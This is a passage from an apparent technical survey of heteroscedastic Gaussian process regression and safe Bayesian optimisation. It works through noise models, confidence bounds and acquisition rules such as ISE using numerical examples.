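Methods that settle on one noise curve treat it as certain. In *Variational Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression* (2011), Lázaro-Gredilla and Titsias keep some of the uncertainty without sampling. They approximate the distribution of v by a Gaussian with mean m and covariance S, and choose m and S to maximise

log N(y; 0, Kₙ + R) − ¼ tr(S) − KL,

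where R is a diagonal matrix with entries exp(mᵢ − Sᵢᵢ/2), tr(S) is the sum of the variances in S, and KL measures how far the Gaussian lies from the prior on v. This expression is never larger than the log probability of the readings, so raising it either improves the approximation or finds a better model. Because the method climbs a single function, an optimiser can reject any step that lowers it, which rules out oscillation.

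The entries of R show how uncertainty about the noise affects a prediction. If Sᵢᵢ is 1, the model weights the reading as if its noise variance were 0.61 · exp(mᵢ). The expected noise variance of a new reading at that setting is higher, at 1.65 · exp(mᵢ). The two values differ because the weight depends on the average of 1/r, while the expected noise variance is the average of r.

Ito derived exact formulas for the mean and variance of f when the noise is uncertain. For one particular noise curve v, the standard formulas give a mean μᵥ(x) and a variance σᵥ²(x). Ito's results, for fixed kernels, amount to

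mean of f(x) = average of μᵥ(x)

variance of f(x) = average of σᵥ²(x) + variance of μᵥ(x),

where the averages and the last variance run over all noise curves, weighted by their probability given the readings. A method with one noise curve omits the last term, which accounts for how much the prediction would change under a different curve.

Ito also shows that f(x) no longer has a Gaussian distribution. Suppose four readings at one setting average 0.8, the prior variance is 1, and, given all the data, the noise variance is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. A method that uses a single noise curve might set the noise variance to 0.158, the midpoint of the two values on a logarithmic scale.

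| Treatment of the noise variance | Standard deviation of f | Lower bound | Chance that f lies below the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value of 0.158, bound at two standard deviations | 0.20 | 0.38 | 8.0% |
| Exact mean and variance, bound at two standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Exact distribution, bound at the 2.3% point | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.3% |

A bound two standard deviations below the mean fails almost twice as often as it would for a Gaussian, even when the mean and variance are correct. This happens because the true distribution is a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, and nearly all the failures come from the wide one. Ito's formula for the whole distribution avoids this error.

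The averages still have no closed form, so Ito estimates them by importance sampling, which draws noise curves from a convenient Gaussian and reweights them to match the correct distribution. Ito needs at least two measurements at every setting to construct that Gaussian. The exact formulas also hold for single measurements, but a user would need another way to draw the noise curves.

Huang and Wong (2025), in *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations*, also average over the kernel parameters (the amplitudes and lengthscales of both GPs and the average log noise variance). They argue that point estimates are inadequate when very different parameter values explain the data about equally well. In their synthetic examples, the full average gave more accurate predictions, better noise estimates and interval coverage closer to the stated level than existing approaches.

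The extra computation makes sense when measurements take a lot of time or resources. Huang and Wong apply their method to the earthquake design of wood-frame buildings, where one simulation takes over 30 hours of processor time. A controller that must choose its next action within milliseconds would not have time to compute such an average.

### Output warping

Output warping does not require a second GP. The user transforms the readings y with an increasing function T, fits a constant-noise GP to T(y), and transforms the predictions back. A fixed amount of noise on the transformed scale corresponds to more noise on the original scale where T is flatter.

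Suppose the noise is proportional to the true value, f(x). Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026), in *tidyHEBO*, write a reading as y = f(x) · exp(sε − s²/2), where ε is a standard normal variable and s sets the noise level. If s is 0.2, the standard deviation of a reading is about 20% of f(x), or 0.2 where f is 1 and 2 where f is 10. Taking logarithms gives log y = log f(x) + sε − s²/2, where the noise level is the same for every x.

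The logarithm works only for positive readings, whereas the Yeo–Johnson transformation accepts any real number and has one adjustable parameter, λ. For a reading y of zero or more, it is ((y + 1)^λ − 1)/λ, which becomes log(y + 1) when λ is 0 and leaves the reading unchanged when λ is 1. A related formula covers negative readings. Estimating λ takes far less data than estimating a whole noise curve.

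The drawback of output warping is that the noise can depend on x only through f(x). Two controllers with the same average tracking error get the same noise variance, even if one is much more consistent than the other. The noise on the positioning axis was modelled to tell such controllers apart. Output warping suits instruments whose error grows with the quantity measured, but it fails if a setting can change the scatter without changing the average.

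Cowen-Rivers, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used output warping in HEBO, an optimiser for choosing the settings of machine learning algorithms. According to Zhukov and colleagues, HEBO first picks the transformation that makes the readings as a group look Gaussian, then fits the GP. Zhukov and colleagues' own version, tidyHEBO, fits λ and the GP together by maximising the probability of the transformed readings plus a term for the slope of T at each reading. Without the slope term, squeezing all the readings together could by itself raise the score.

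Zhukov and colleagues illustrate the difference with percentage noise on a sine curve. The joint fit's uncertainty bands followed the scatter best, the separate fit's came next, and the unwarped GP's were clearly wrong. They judged this by eye and say it is not a quantitative test of calibration.

The other tests measure how quickly an optimiser finds good settings. The first two columns of the table show the remaining distance to the optimum, summed over 100 trials (median over 30 runs), so lower is better. The last column is a score for tuning machine learning algorithms, where higher is better.

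| | Ackley function | Hartmann function | Bayesmark tuning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tidyHEBO | 25.5 | 18.0 | 92.64 |
| HEBO | 78.7 | 14.2 | 93.34 |
| Constant-noise GP without warping | 57.5 | 20.4 | 89.69 |
| Random search | 85.2 | 51.3 | 86.70 |

On 19 emulated tasks from chemistry and materials science, tidyHEBO had the best average rank of five methods, 1.53. This suggests that it optimises well, but provides little evidence about its noise model. Both HEBO and tidyHEBO also warp the inputs and choose trials differently from the unwarped GP, so the scores do not isolate the effect of output warping. None of the competitors used a second GP for the noise, so the results do not compare that approach with output warping.

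Warping also changes which quantity a confidence bound covers. With percentage noise, transforming the prediction back from the logarithmic scale gives the median reading, which is below the average f(x) by about 2% when s = 0.2 and 39% when s = 1. A safety constraint on average performance needs a correction for this difference.

### Too few readings

Even with a perfectly known f, a single residual e carries little information about the noise. The standard deviation of log e² is about 2.2, so one residual typically misjudges the noise variance by a factor of nine. Averaging log e² over ten residuals in a region with steady noise reduces the typical error to a factor of two. The logarithm is convenient, but averaging the squares themselves would need only about 40% as many readings for the same relative precision.

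Getting the noise variance wrong by a factor of two affects safety, more so when the estimate is too low. In the two-setting example, with four readings at the noisy setting, using half the correct variance raises the lower bound's failure rate from 2.3% to 7.6%. Using twice the correct variance reduces the rate to 0.5% but slows exploration. In a search with four gains and a few dozen trials, hardly any region contains ten readings. A strong prior that keeps the noise curve nearly constant is then safer than a flexible one, and users have reason to set the prior's average noise level somewhat high.

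### Signal mistaken for noise

More readings do not help if the model attributes noise to changes in f, or changes in f to noise. Suppose two nearby settings give readings of 0.5 and −0.5, and the prior variance of f is 1. Either f is practically the same at both settings and the noise variance is 0.5, or the measurements are exact and f changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two settings. The readings are only 1.3 times as probable under the second explanation as under the first, which is almost no reason to prefer either. Repeating the measurement at one of the two settings would soon distinguish the explanations, while readings at new settings help only if they are close enough together to trace the changes in f.

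Mistaking fast changes in f for noise is dangerous because the posterior variance of f does not include the noise. Suppose f is a sine wave between −1 and 1, and an engineer takes 20 noise-free measurements spaced too widely to reveal the wave. The readings look like noise with a variance of 0.5 around a constant near zero. If the model treats f as constant, its posterior standard deviation is only about 0.16. The lower bound on f is then about −0.31, but f is below that at 40% of the settings. The model still predicts the spread of new readings quite well, so checking its predictive intervals would not reveal the error.

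Bloor and colleagues show a milder form of this confusion in a second simulated problem, where the transitions are almost free of noise but the value function has a steep step. A small error in the predicted position of the step produces large errors of opposite sign on either side of it. The noise GP assigns high variances there, although these errors don't come from randomness in the process and would shrink with more data.

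This reduced the error in one part of the domain and increased it in another. Beyond the step, the average error of the value function was 0.023, compared with 0.105 for a single fitted noise level. In the half of the domain that contained the step, the error was 0.121, compared with 0.098 for the single level, because the model gave little weight to the readings that could have located the step. The resulting decisions were still slightly better overall, with an average shortfall from the best possible return of 0.023 instead of 0.035. The trade-off could be different for safe exploration, where the lower bound has to reflect steep drops in f.

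## Deciding which points are safe

A safety limit can apply to the average result at a setting or to each run there. Average safety means that f(x) ≥ h, where h is the threshold. Outcome safety means that each outcome y = f(x) + ε stays at or above h with some high probability, such as 99%. Control engineers call this second requirement a chance constraint.

Suppose an engineer knows that the average outcome at some setting is 0.5 above the limit. The setting is then safe on average, whatever the noise. But if the noise is Gaussian, a single outcome falls below the limit 1.3% of the time when the noise variance r is 0.05, and 24% of the time when r is 0.5.

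The source of the noise determines which requirement matters. An imprecise sensor can give a reading below the limit while the machine is still within it, but if the machine itself behaves differently from run to run, a low outcome is a real breach. For the drone, the noise mostly represented differences in starting position, so a low score meant the flight had actually gone badly.

Most of the theory concerns average safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), for example, places the limits on underlying functions that experiments reveal only with noise. Bottero and colleagues calculate the probability that a setting is unsafe as

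Φ((h − μ(x)) / σ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The noise of the next run does not appear in this formula. The probability that the next outcome breaches the limit is

Φ((h − μ(x)) / √(σ²(x) + r(x))).

With more data, the first probability approaches zero wherever the average is above the limit, but the second does not.

A guarantee that holds "with high probability" can still apply to the average outcome. Because readings are noisy, *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) requires a constraint to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. That probability covers the risk that the optimiser misjudges the noise-free constraint function because of noisy data, but it does not limit how often single runs are unsafe.

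### Margins for single outcomes

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Adaptive Active Learning of Unknown Constraints* (2023) separates the two kinds of uncertainty and lets the user set a confidence level for each noisy constraint. With Gaussian noise and a tolerated risk of 1% per run, outcome safety amounts to a margin on the average:

f(x) ≥ h + 2.33 √r(x).

The margin is 0.52 when r is 0.05 and 1.64 when r is 0.5. Because f is unknown, a cautious search replaces it with its lower confidence bound and requires lcb(x) − 2.33 √r(x) ≥ h.

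Merging ignorance and scatter into a single margin, 2.33 √(σ²(x) + r(x)), gives a smaller margin than adding two separate ones, but it can understate the risk of repeated runs at one setting, because the scatter changes with every run while f stays the same. In the noisy setting from the earlier two-setting example, four readings leave a posterior standard deviation of 0.33 and r is 0.5, so the merged margin is 1.82. If the predicted mean clears the limit by exactly that margin and f lies two posterior standard deviations below the mean, about 5% of runs at that setting will breach the limit, not 1%.

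Small risks also add up over a search. If each of thirty runs has a 1% risk of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 26%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a risk of 0.17% per run and a margin of 2.93 √r(x).

Online conformal prediction does not need a noise model because it adjusts the confidence multiplier β after each trial. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, describe a trial of a blood-pressure drug in which at most 1% of patients may fall short of their outcome under standard treatment by more than a set tolerance. Each breach raises β, and each safe trial lowers it a little. With an update rate of 0.4, a single breach can raise β from 0.67 to 1.63. If breaches continue, β becomes infinite and the search falls back on treatments already known to be safe.

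This method can react to breaches only after they occur. It also limits only their overall rate, so all of them could occur at the noisiest settings. It suits long runs better than short ones. For example, if β starts at 0.67, the update rate is 0.4 and the tolerated breach rate is 1%, β can decrease after a safe trial only if the run has more than 225 trials, so it could not do so in a controller search with a few dozen trials.

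### Noise where nobody has measured

The lower bound for average safety, μ(x) − βσ(x), depends on the noise only at measured settings, so the engineer can judge an untried setting without knowing how noisy it is. To judge outcome safety, the engineer also needs r(x), the noise at the untried setting.

A safe search usually begins in a low-noise region around a controller that works, so any estimate of r(x) further out is an extrapolation. If a second GP models log r(x), its predictive mean and standard deviation return to their prior values a few lengthscales beyond the data. The noise estimate there depends almost entirely on the user's assumptions.

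Suppose the noise variance is 0.05 in the starting region and 0.5 at a distant setting, and the starting region also determines the prior mean for the noise. The engineer knows the average outcome at the distant setting and accepts the setting if the margin between that average and the safety limit is just large enough for a 1% risk of crossing the limit.

| Noise variance assumed at the distant setting | Value | Margin | Actual chance of a breach |
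|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mean | 0.05 | 0.52 | 23% |
| Two standard deviations above it, if the prior standard deviation of log r is 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 11% |
| Two standard deviations above it, if the prior standard deviation of log r is 1 | 0.37 | 1.41 | 2.3% |
| True value | 0.5 | 1.64 | 1% |

An upper bound on the noise helps only if the prior allows the noise to vary enough. Fitting that prior to data from the starting region can make the bound less reliable. The noise hardly varies there, so the fitted standard deviation of log r will tend to be small, and the model will predict low noise everywhere with little uncertainty.

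Smaller steps reduce the problem if the noise changes gradually. If log r(x) can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, then the noise variance can rise at most 1.8-fold over a distance of 0.3, and a tenfold rise takes a distance of at least 1.15. The search could then move outwards in short steps and update its noise estimate at each one. SafeOpt applies the same reasoning to f, and both approaches have the weakness that someone has to supply the limit on the rate of change. Stepping outwards in this way also requires good noise estimates at the edge of the safe set, where readings are scarce.

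With average safety, the difficulty appears only after the first reading. Suppose a search takes one reading at the noisy setting, where the noise variance r is 0.5, but the model still assumes 0.05. With a prior variance of 1, the model's posterior standard deviation drops to 0.22, while its prediction has a typical error of 0.68. The true value then falls below the lower two-standard-deviation bound 26% of the time. Until the noise estimate is corrected, the search may use this bound to certify settings further out as safe.

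### One noise bound for the whole domain

The margins above take the lower confidence bound on f as given. How wide that bound must be depends on the noise. The simplest valid choice covers all settings with one worst-case variance, r_max. The noise does not have to be Gaussian, but its tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with this variance, a condition that mathematicians call sub-Gaussian. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, state the standard result, which in the notation used here gives

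β = ‖f‖ + √(r_max / r) · √(2 log(1/δ) + 2γ).

Here r is the constant noise variance in the GP, ‖f‖ is the norm, δ is the failure probability and γ is the largest information gain, the last three as introduced with SafeOpt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within β posterior standard deviations of the mean at every setting in every round.

This formula gives a multiplier of 2.8 if r equals r_max in the earlier example, where SafeOpt's original formula gave about 211. The multiplier still grows with the number of measurements. In a domain with room for 30 unrelated settings, 30 readings with r = r_max = 0.5 and a prior variance of 1 bring the noise part of the multiplier to about 6.2. Practitioners often use a total multiplier of 2 or 3.

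If the GP assumes too little noise, its bounds must be widened by an amount that depends on the ratio r_max / r. For example, if the GP assumes a noise variance of r = 0.05 but the true variance can reach r_max = 0.5, the noise part of β has to be 3.2 times as large. A GP with a typical noise level can therefore still give valid bounds, provided the user knows r_max and increases β accordingly.

The bounds are wide partly because each point is chosen using earlier readings. A reading that is too high by chance can make neighbouring settings look safe, while one that is too low can keep the search away from that area, so no later reading corrects it. Narrower bounds hold when the measurement plan does not depend on the noise, and *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) extends one of them to noise variances that change between measurements. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds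 for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) explains that adaptive choices require the wider bounds. A safe search is always adaptive because its readings determine which settings it may try.

Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that a bound that holds for every kernel must grow with γ. They construct a kernel on a two-dimensional domain and an adaptive sequence of measurements for which, with probability at least 6/11, the error at one fixed point is as large as the standard formula allows, up to a constant factor. It remains open whether a smaller multiplier would be enough for the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, the usual choices in controller tuning.

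The other factor, the posterior standard deviation, can be improved somewhat. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2024) replaces the posterior variance with a quantity that is never larger and proves that the resulting bound gives a larger safe region than two existing bounds. It assumes that the user knows the noise variance.

### Weighting each reading by its noise

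Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, derived a bound for noise that varies with x. They assume that the user knows a function r(x) such that the noise at x has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance r(x). Their proof divides each reading by its own noise standard deviation, √r(xᵢ), and rescales the corresponding part of the model in the same way. After this step all the readings have the same noise level, so the standard theorem applies. With the posterior mean and variance of the heteroscedastic GP, the multiplier becomes

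β = ‖f‖ + √(2 log(1/δ) + log det(I + Rₙ⁻¹Kₙ)).

The determinant measures how much information the actual readings carry. Like the posterior, it depends on the noise only at the measured settings. Kirschner and Krause developed the bound for optimisation without safety constraints, but a SafeOpt-like search can use it in the same way as the standard bound.

The two-setting example shows the effect with four readings at each setting, assuming the norm of f is 1 and δ is 5%. Both rows use the information gain of the eight readings actually taken, so that the comparison is fair.

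| | β | Half-width at the quiet setting | Half-width at the noisy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case constant, r = 0.5 | 4.22 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Weighted by r(x) | 4.55 | 0.51 | 1.52 |

Weighting narrows the interval at the quiet setting by almost two thirds. It slightly widens the interval at the noisy setting, because the more informative quiet readings increase the determinant, which raises β at every setting. The gain is therefore largest for a search that mostly samples quiet regions but has to allow for a noisy one somewhere in the domain.

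Kirschner and Krause leave learning r(x) to future work. Bloor and colleagues go further in their analysis of value functions for reinforcement learning. Their theorem covers a noise variance fixed in advance or calculated from earlier episodes, as long as its value does not depend on the outcome it describes. It does not cover variances re-estimated afterwards, including those in their own algorithm.

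The restriction matters because the proof requires each weighted error to average zero, given everything known before the reading. If a surprisingly low reading raises the model's noise estimate at that point, the reading gets less weight because it was low, and the weighted errors may no longer average zero.

Fixing the variance beforehand solves this problem but makes average safety depend on extrapolation again. The first time the search enters a noisy region, it has to assign the reading a variance based on quieter settings. Bloor and colleagues' bound can account for an error in the assigned variance if the user knows how large the error could be. For instance, if the true variance is up to four times the assigned one, the noise part of their bound doubles. A tenfold error, as in the example above, would multiply it by 3.2.

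### Sampling the noise

Tokmak and colleagues take a different approach, which also covers noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. They assume that the user can draw samples from the noise distribution, for example with a computer model of the sensor. They use the largest draw as a bound on the noise in the actual measurement. They guarantee safety on average.

The user sets two small probabilities. The first, ν, is the tolerated chance that the actual noise exceeds its bound. The second, κ, is the tolerated chance that unrepresentative draws produce a bound that fails with probability greater than ν. Step t of the search proceeds as follows.

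1. Set κₜ = 6κ/(π²t²). These values add up to κ over an infinite number of steps.
2. For a single unknown function, find the smallest m for which (1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ κₜ, and draw m noise values.
3. Let bₜ be the largest absolute value among the draws.
4. Calculate β from the bounds b₁, …, bₜ and form the confidence intervals, intersecting them with the earlier ones.
5. Expand the safe set and choose the next setting as SafeOpt does, with the norm of f in place of the constant L.
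6. Measure there, or stop if the confidence interval at that setting is already narrower than a chosen threshold.

The formula in step 2 comes from the chance that a bound is too low. If ν is 0.1, this happens when every draw misses the most extreme 10% of the noise distribution, which has probability 0.9ᵐ for m draws. Tokmak and colleagues use ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, which requires 71 draws at step 1 and 171 at step 200. With two unknown functions, such as a reward and a separate constraint, the numbers are 94 and 201. The number of draws grows roughly in proportion to 1/ν but only logarithmically as κ falls.

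The GP in this method is an ordinary one with a fixed noise variance, here r₀. Varying noise enters only through the multiplier,

β = ‖f‖ + √(a/r₀) · √(b₁² + … + bₜ²),

where a = Λ/(Λ + r₀) and Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. For a kernel with unit variance and a small r₀, a is close to 1.

Every setting shares this β, so one noisy reading widens all the intervals, even at settings where the noise is low. Suppose nine readings have noise bounds of 0.1 and the tenth has a bound of 1. The tenth reading raises the square root of the sum of the squared bounds from 0.3 to 1.04, which makes the noise part of β about 3.5 times as large. In Kirschner and Krause's bound, a noisy reading adds less to β than a quiet one would, because it carries less information.

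The formula also gives no credit for averaging. If all t readings are at one setting and each has the noise bound b, the half-width there is

‖f‖ √(r₀/(t + r₀)) + b · t/(t + r₀).

As t grows, the half-width approaches b instead of zero. The bound must hold even if all the errors have the same sign and their maximum size, in which case repeated readings would not help. Spreading the readings over several settings does not bring the half-width below about b either. Intersecting intervals from different steps can narrow them further, but only if their centres shift. A weighted bound does shrink towards zero at a setting that the engineer keeps measuring.

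This makes it doubtful that the search will stop. Tokmak and colleagues say that their theorem gives a finite stopping time only if β grows no faster than √t, but they do not prove that β meets this condition. Even √t growth would generally be too fast, because the theorem requires t to exceed a multiple of β²γ, and β² would then grow in proportion to t while γ also rises. With constant noise, the bounds bₜ do not shrink, so β grows at least as fast as √t.

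### What the tests compared

In their first synthetic test, Tokmak and colleagues used uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001 at every setting. Their algorithm and a standard safe search with a noise parameter of 0.001 both found the maximum without a safety breach. The random test function had a norm of exactly 1, and they gave their algorithm this value.

In the other synthetic test, they made the noise depend on the setting a by multiplying |a|/5 by a Student-t variable with ten degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does. The standard search breached the limit, while their own explored more cautiously and stayed safe.

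However, the standard search in effect treated noisy readings as exact. Its noise parameter was 10⁻⁵, while the standard deviation of the simulated noise at a = 0.5 is about 0.11, or 11,000 times as large. The GP's fixed noise variance was 0.001, so for ten readings the noise would add less than 0.01 to the standard multiplier, even with a failure probability of 0.1%.

The result shows that a safe search can fail if it almost ignores the noise, but not that the noise bound has to vary with the setting. Although Student-t noise has tails too heavy for any constant to satisfy the standard theorem, a constant near 0.2 would have made the standard search much more cautious. Tokmak and colleagues did not test such a value. They also show only one run of each method with this noise, which is not enough to estimate how often either would breach the limit.

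They then tuned a controller for a simulated Franka robot arm that had to reach a target position. Two parameters set the balance between accuracy and control effort. The reward favoured reaching the target quickly with small inputs, and the constraint required the distance to the target to decrease sufficiently. Safe exploration was difficult here because the best rewards lay where the constraint values were low. Starting from one safe setting, the search improved the reward over 200 steps without violating the constraint.

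Tokmak and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise with a constant variance of 10⁻⁴ for this run, so it provides no evidence about state-dependent noise. The run also illustrates the stopping problem, because the noise bounds would be about 0.027, making each new interval at least 0.05 wide, while the stopping threshold was 0.001.

On a real machine, the engineer would first have to obtain the noise distribution at each setting the search tries. Tokmak and colleagues suggest using a Gaussian for convenience when only a sub-Gaussian bound is available, and they name data-driven noise models as future work. If the samples had to come from real runs, the first step's 71 samples would already exceed the total number of runs that many controller searches allow.

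### From one step to the whole search

Tokmak and colleagues' proof of safety has a gap. Their first theorem shows that, with confidence 1 − κ, the chance of the noise exceeding its bound is at most ν at every step. But the confidence intervals rely on the noise bounds from all the steps so far. The proof assumes that the whole noise sequence stays within its bounds with probability 1 − ν, which does not follow from the theorem. If the noise had an independent 10% chance of exceeding its bound at each step, the first ten readings would all stay within their bounds only 35% of the time.

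The chance per step is lower, because the largest of m draws usually lies well beyond the 90% point. For any continuous noise distribution, the actual noise and each of the m draws are equally likely to be the largest, so the actual noise exceeds all the draws with probability 1/(m + 1). This is 1.4% at step 1 and 0.6% at step 200. Over 200 steps with one function, the noise exceeds its bound 1.3 times on average, and about a quarter of searches would have no such step.

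A confidence interval can still be valid when an error exceeds its bound, because the formula for β requires only that the sum of the squared bounds be at least as large as the sum of the squared errors. With constant Gaussian noise, the first sum is typically about eight times the second after many readings, so one large error does little harm. If the noise varies, a single reading from a noisy setting can dominate both sums, and the interval's validity then depends on that reading's error staying within its bound. This could happen repeatedly as a search moves from a quiet region into a noisy one.

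A stricter choice of ν would close the gap for a search of fixed length. For a total failure probability of 10% over 200 steps, each step could allow 0.05%. With one function, the method would then need about 15,000 draws at step 1 and 36,000 at step 200. A computer can generate that many in moments if the engineer knows the noise distribution. For Gaussian noise, the bound at step 200 would rise from just under three standard deviations to just over four, so the intervals would widen by up to half.

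## Choosing where to measure next

The safe set usually contains many settings, and an acquisition rule picks the one to measure next. A poor rule wastes more time when trials are slow. In materials research, for example, a single experiment can take days to weeks (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*).

SafeOpt picks the possible maximiser or expander with the widest confidence interval, usually the one with the largest posterior variance. This works well if all readings are equally reliable, but if the noise varies, SafeOpt can use most of its trials on the least reliable readings.

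### Why the largest posterior variance misleads

In the two-setting example (prior variance 1, r = 0.05 at the quiet setting and 0.5 at the noisy one), the posterior variance after n readings at a setting is r/(n + r). One reading at the quiet setting reduces it to 0.048, but reaching the same value takes ten readings at the noisy setting.

A rule that always measures where the posterior variance is largest therefore takes ten noisy readings for every quiet one. It keeps returning to the noisy locations because uncertainty falls most slowly there.

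This happens only if the GP models the noise as varying between settings. With the pooled noise variance of 0.275, the posterior variance falls at the same rate at both settings, so the rule divides the readings equally. An engineer who switches to a heteroscedastic GP but keeps the same acquisition rule will therefore run far more trials at the noisy setting.

### The information in one measurement

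A better rule also considers how much a reading at x would teach the model. The usual measure is the information gain, the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a Gaussian with variance v it is ½ ln(2πe·v). Before a reading at x, the variance of f(x) is σ²(x). Afterwards it is

σ²(x) · r(x) / (σ²(x) + r(x)).

Subtracting the entropy after the reading from the entropy before it gives

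information gain = ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/r(x)).

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The formula also gives the information gained about the whole function, because the reading depends on f only through its value at x.

If r is constant, the setting with the largest posterior variance also has the largest information gain, so both rules make the same choice. If r varies, the information gain is largest where the ratio σ²(x)/r(x) is largest. In the example, with a posterior variance of 1 at both settings, a reading provides 1.52 nats at the quiet setting and 0.55 at the noisy one. The noisy setting would need ten times the posterior variance of the quiet one to provide as much information.

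The rule still takes readings at noisy settings. After n readings at a setting, the ratio σ²/r is 1/(n + r), so the next reading provides ½ ln(1 + 1/(n + r)) nats. Once n exceeds about five, r hardly affects this value. The sixth reading provides 0.090 nats at the quiet setting and 0.084 at the noisy one. The rule therefore starts at the quiet setting and then alternates between the two.

### Dividing 22 measurements between two settings

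Suppose the engineer can afford 22 readings in total. The best division depends on the goal.

| Goal | Quiet readings | Noisy readings | Posterior variance, quiet | Posterior variance, noisy | Average variance | Total information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal posterior variance | 2 | 20 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 3.71 |
| Lowest average variance | 5 | 17 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 4.09 |
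| Most total information | 11 | 11 | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 4.27 |

When there are many readings, making the posterior variance equal across settings requires the number of readings at each setting to be proportional to its noise variance, r. Minimizing the average posterior variance requires the number to be proportional to √r, and gaining the most information requires almost the same number at every setting.

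Equalising the posterior variance makes the largest remaining variance as small as possible. This suits an engineer who needs a narrow confidence bound at every setting, including the noisiest. The right rule for that engineer is to measure where the posterior variance is largest, even though this puts 20 of the 22 readings at the noisy setting.

Minimising the average posterior variance suits someone who wants an accurate map of f, because this average is the expected squared error of the predicted mean. An engineer choosing one reading at a time measures where the reading will reduce this average most. If the values of f at different settings are uncorrelated, a reading at x reduces the posterior variance at x by σ⁴(x)/(σ²(x) + r(x)).

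The gain in total information depends on the proportional reduction in variance, so halving the variance gains 0.35 nats whether it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.004 to 0.002. The rule therefore keeps measuring the quiet setting even when its value is already known precisely, which may not help with safety. Suppose the predicted mean is 0.4 above the safety limit at both settings and β is 2. With 11 readings at each setting, the lower bound at the noisy one is about 0.02 below the limit, so the engineer cannot confirm that it is safe. The other two divisions of the readings put both lower bounds above the limit.

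Similar goals apply when one trial produces many readings. In *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) plan ramps, along which a machine's inputs move steadily from one value to another while sensors record the response. The GP gives a covariance matrix for the function values along each possible ramp. Zimmer and colleagues list three ways to score this matrix: its trace, which reflects the average variance; its largest eigenvalue, which reflects the most uncertain direction; and its determinant, which is closely related to the information gain. They use the determinant and consider only ramps that are safe along their whole length with a chosen probability.

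Their model assumes constant noise, and the determinant of Σ does not include the noise. Suppose two ramps each produce two uncorrelated readings with σ² = 0.4. The determinant of Σ is 0.16 for both, even if one ramp crosses a quiet region and the other a noisy one. With varying noise, the information gain of a ramp is ½ ln det(I + R⁻¹Σ), where R contains the noise variances along it. The gain is 2.20 nats for the quiet ramp (noise variance r = 0.05) and 0.59 nats for the noisy one (r = 0.5).

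### When the noisy setting is the only way forward

A safe search measures one setting partly to find out whether others are safe, and sometimes only a noisy setting can provide this information.

Suppose an engineer knows that a starting setting x is safe and wants to certify a neighbouring setting z. The prior mean is at the safety limit, the prior variance is 1, the correlation between f(x) and f(z) is 0.9, and β is 2. If the readings at x average 1.2 above the limit, one reading is enough to certify z when r(x) is 0.05, but seven are needed when r(x) is 0.5. No number of readings at a low-noise setting uncorrelated with z would be enough to certify it.

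The seven noisy readings are therefore worthwhile if z leads to a large new region. A rule that avoids noisy settings, or penalises them too heavily, could leave that region unexplored. If a quiet setting also gives information about z, the acquisition rule has to account for both its cleaner readings and its weaker correlation with z.

### Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration

Bottero and colleagues proposed such a rule, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), in 2022. It measures how much a reading at x would reveal about whether another setting z is safe, rather than about the value of f. Each round works as follows.

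1. The GP for the constraint defines the safe set: all settings whose lower confidence bound is at or above the limit h, plus the starting setting.
2. Every setting z in the whole domain gets an indicator, which is 1 if f(z) ≥ h and 0 otherwise. According to the GP, it is 0 with probability p = Φ((h − μ(z))/σ(z)).
3. ISE calculates the entropy of this indicator, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is highest, at ln 2 or 0.69 nats, when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and it approaches zero as the answer becomes certain.
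4. For each pair of settings x and z, ISE calculates how much a reading at x would reduce this entropy on average, over all the values the reading could take.
5. ISE searches for the pair with the largest reduction. The setting x must lie in the safe set, while z can be anywhere.
6. The engineer measures at x and updates the GP.

The average in step 4 has no exact formula, so ISE approximates the entropy. Let R = (μ(z) − h)/σ(z) be the number of posterior standard deviations between the predicted mean at z and the limit. The approximation is

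entropy ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c₁R²), with c₁ = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.

It is very close near the limit. If the predicted mean is one standard deviation away, the exact entropy is 0.437 nats and the approximation 0.438. At two standard deviations the values are 0.109 and 0.110. With this formula the average becomes a Gaussian integral, and the result is

gain(x, z) = ln 2 · [exp(−c₁R²) − √((1 − q)/(1 − c₂q)) · exp(−c₁R²/(1 − c₂q))],

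where c₂ = 1 − 2c₁ ≈ 0.082. The noise enters only through

q = ρ²(x, z) · σ²(x)/(σ²(x) + r(x)),

where ρ²(x, z) is the squared posterior correlation between f(x) and f(z). Bottero and colleagues write the formula with a single noise variance, and r(x) takes its place when the noise varies. The gain increases with q. A reading at x is therefore more useful if x is closely related to z, if f(x) is still uncertain and if the noise at x is low.

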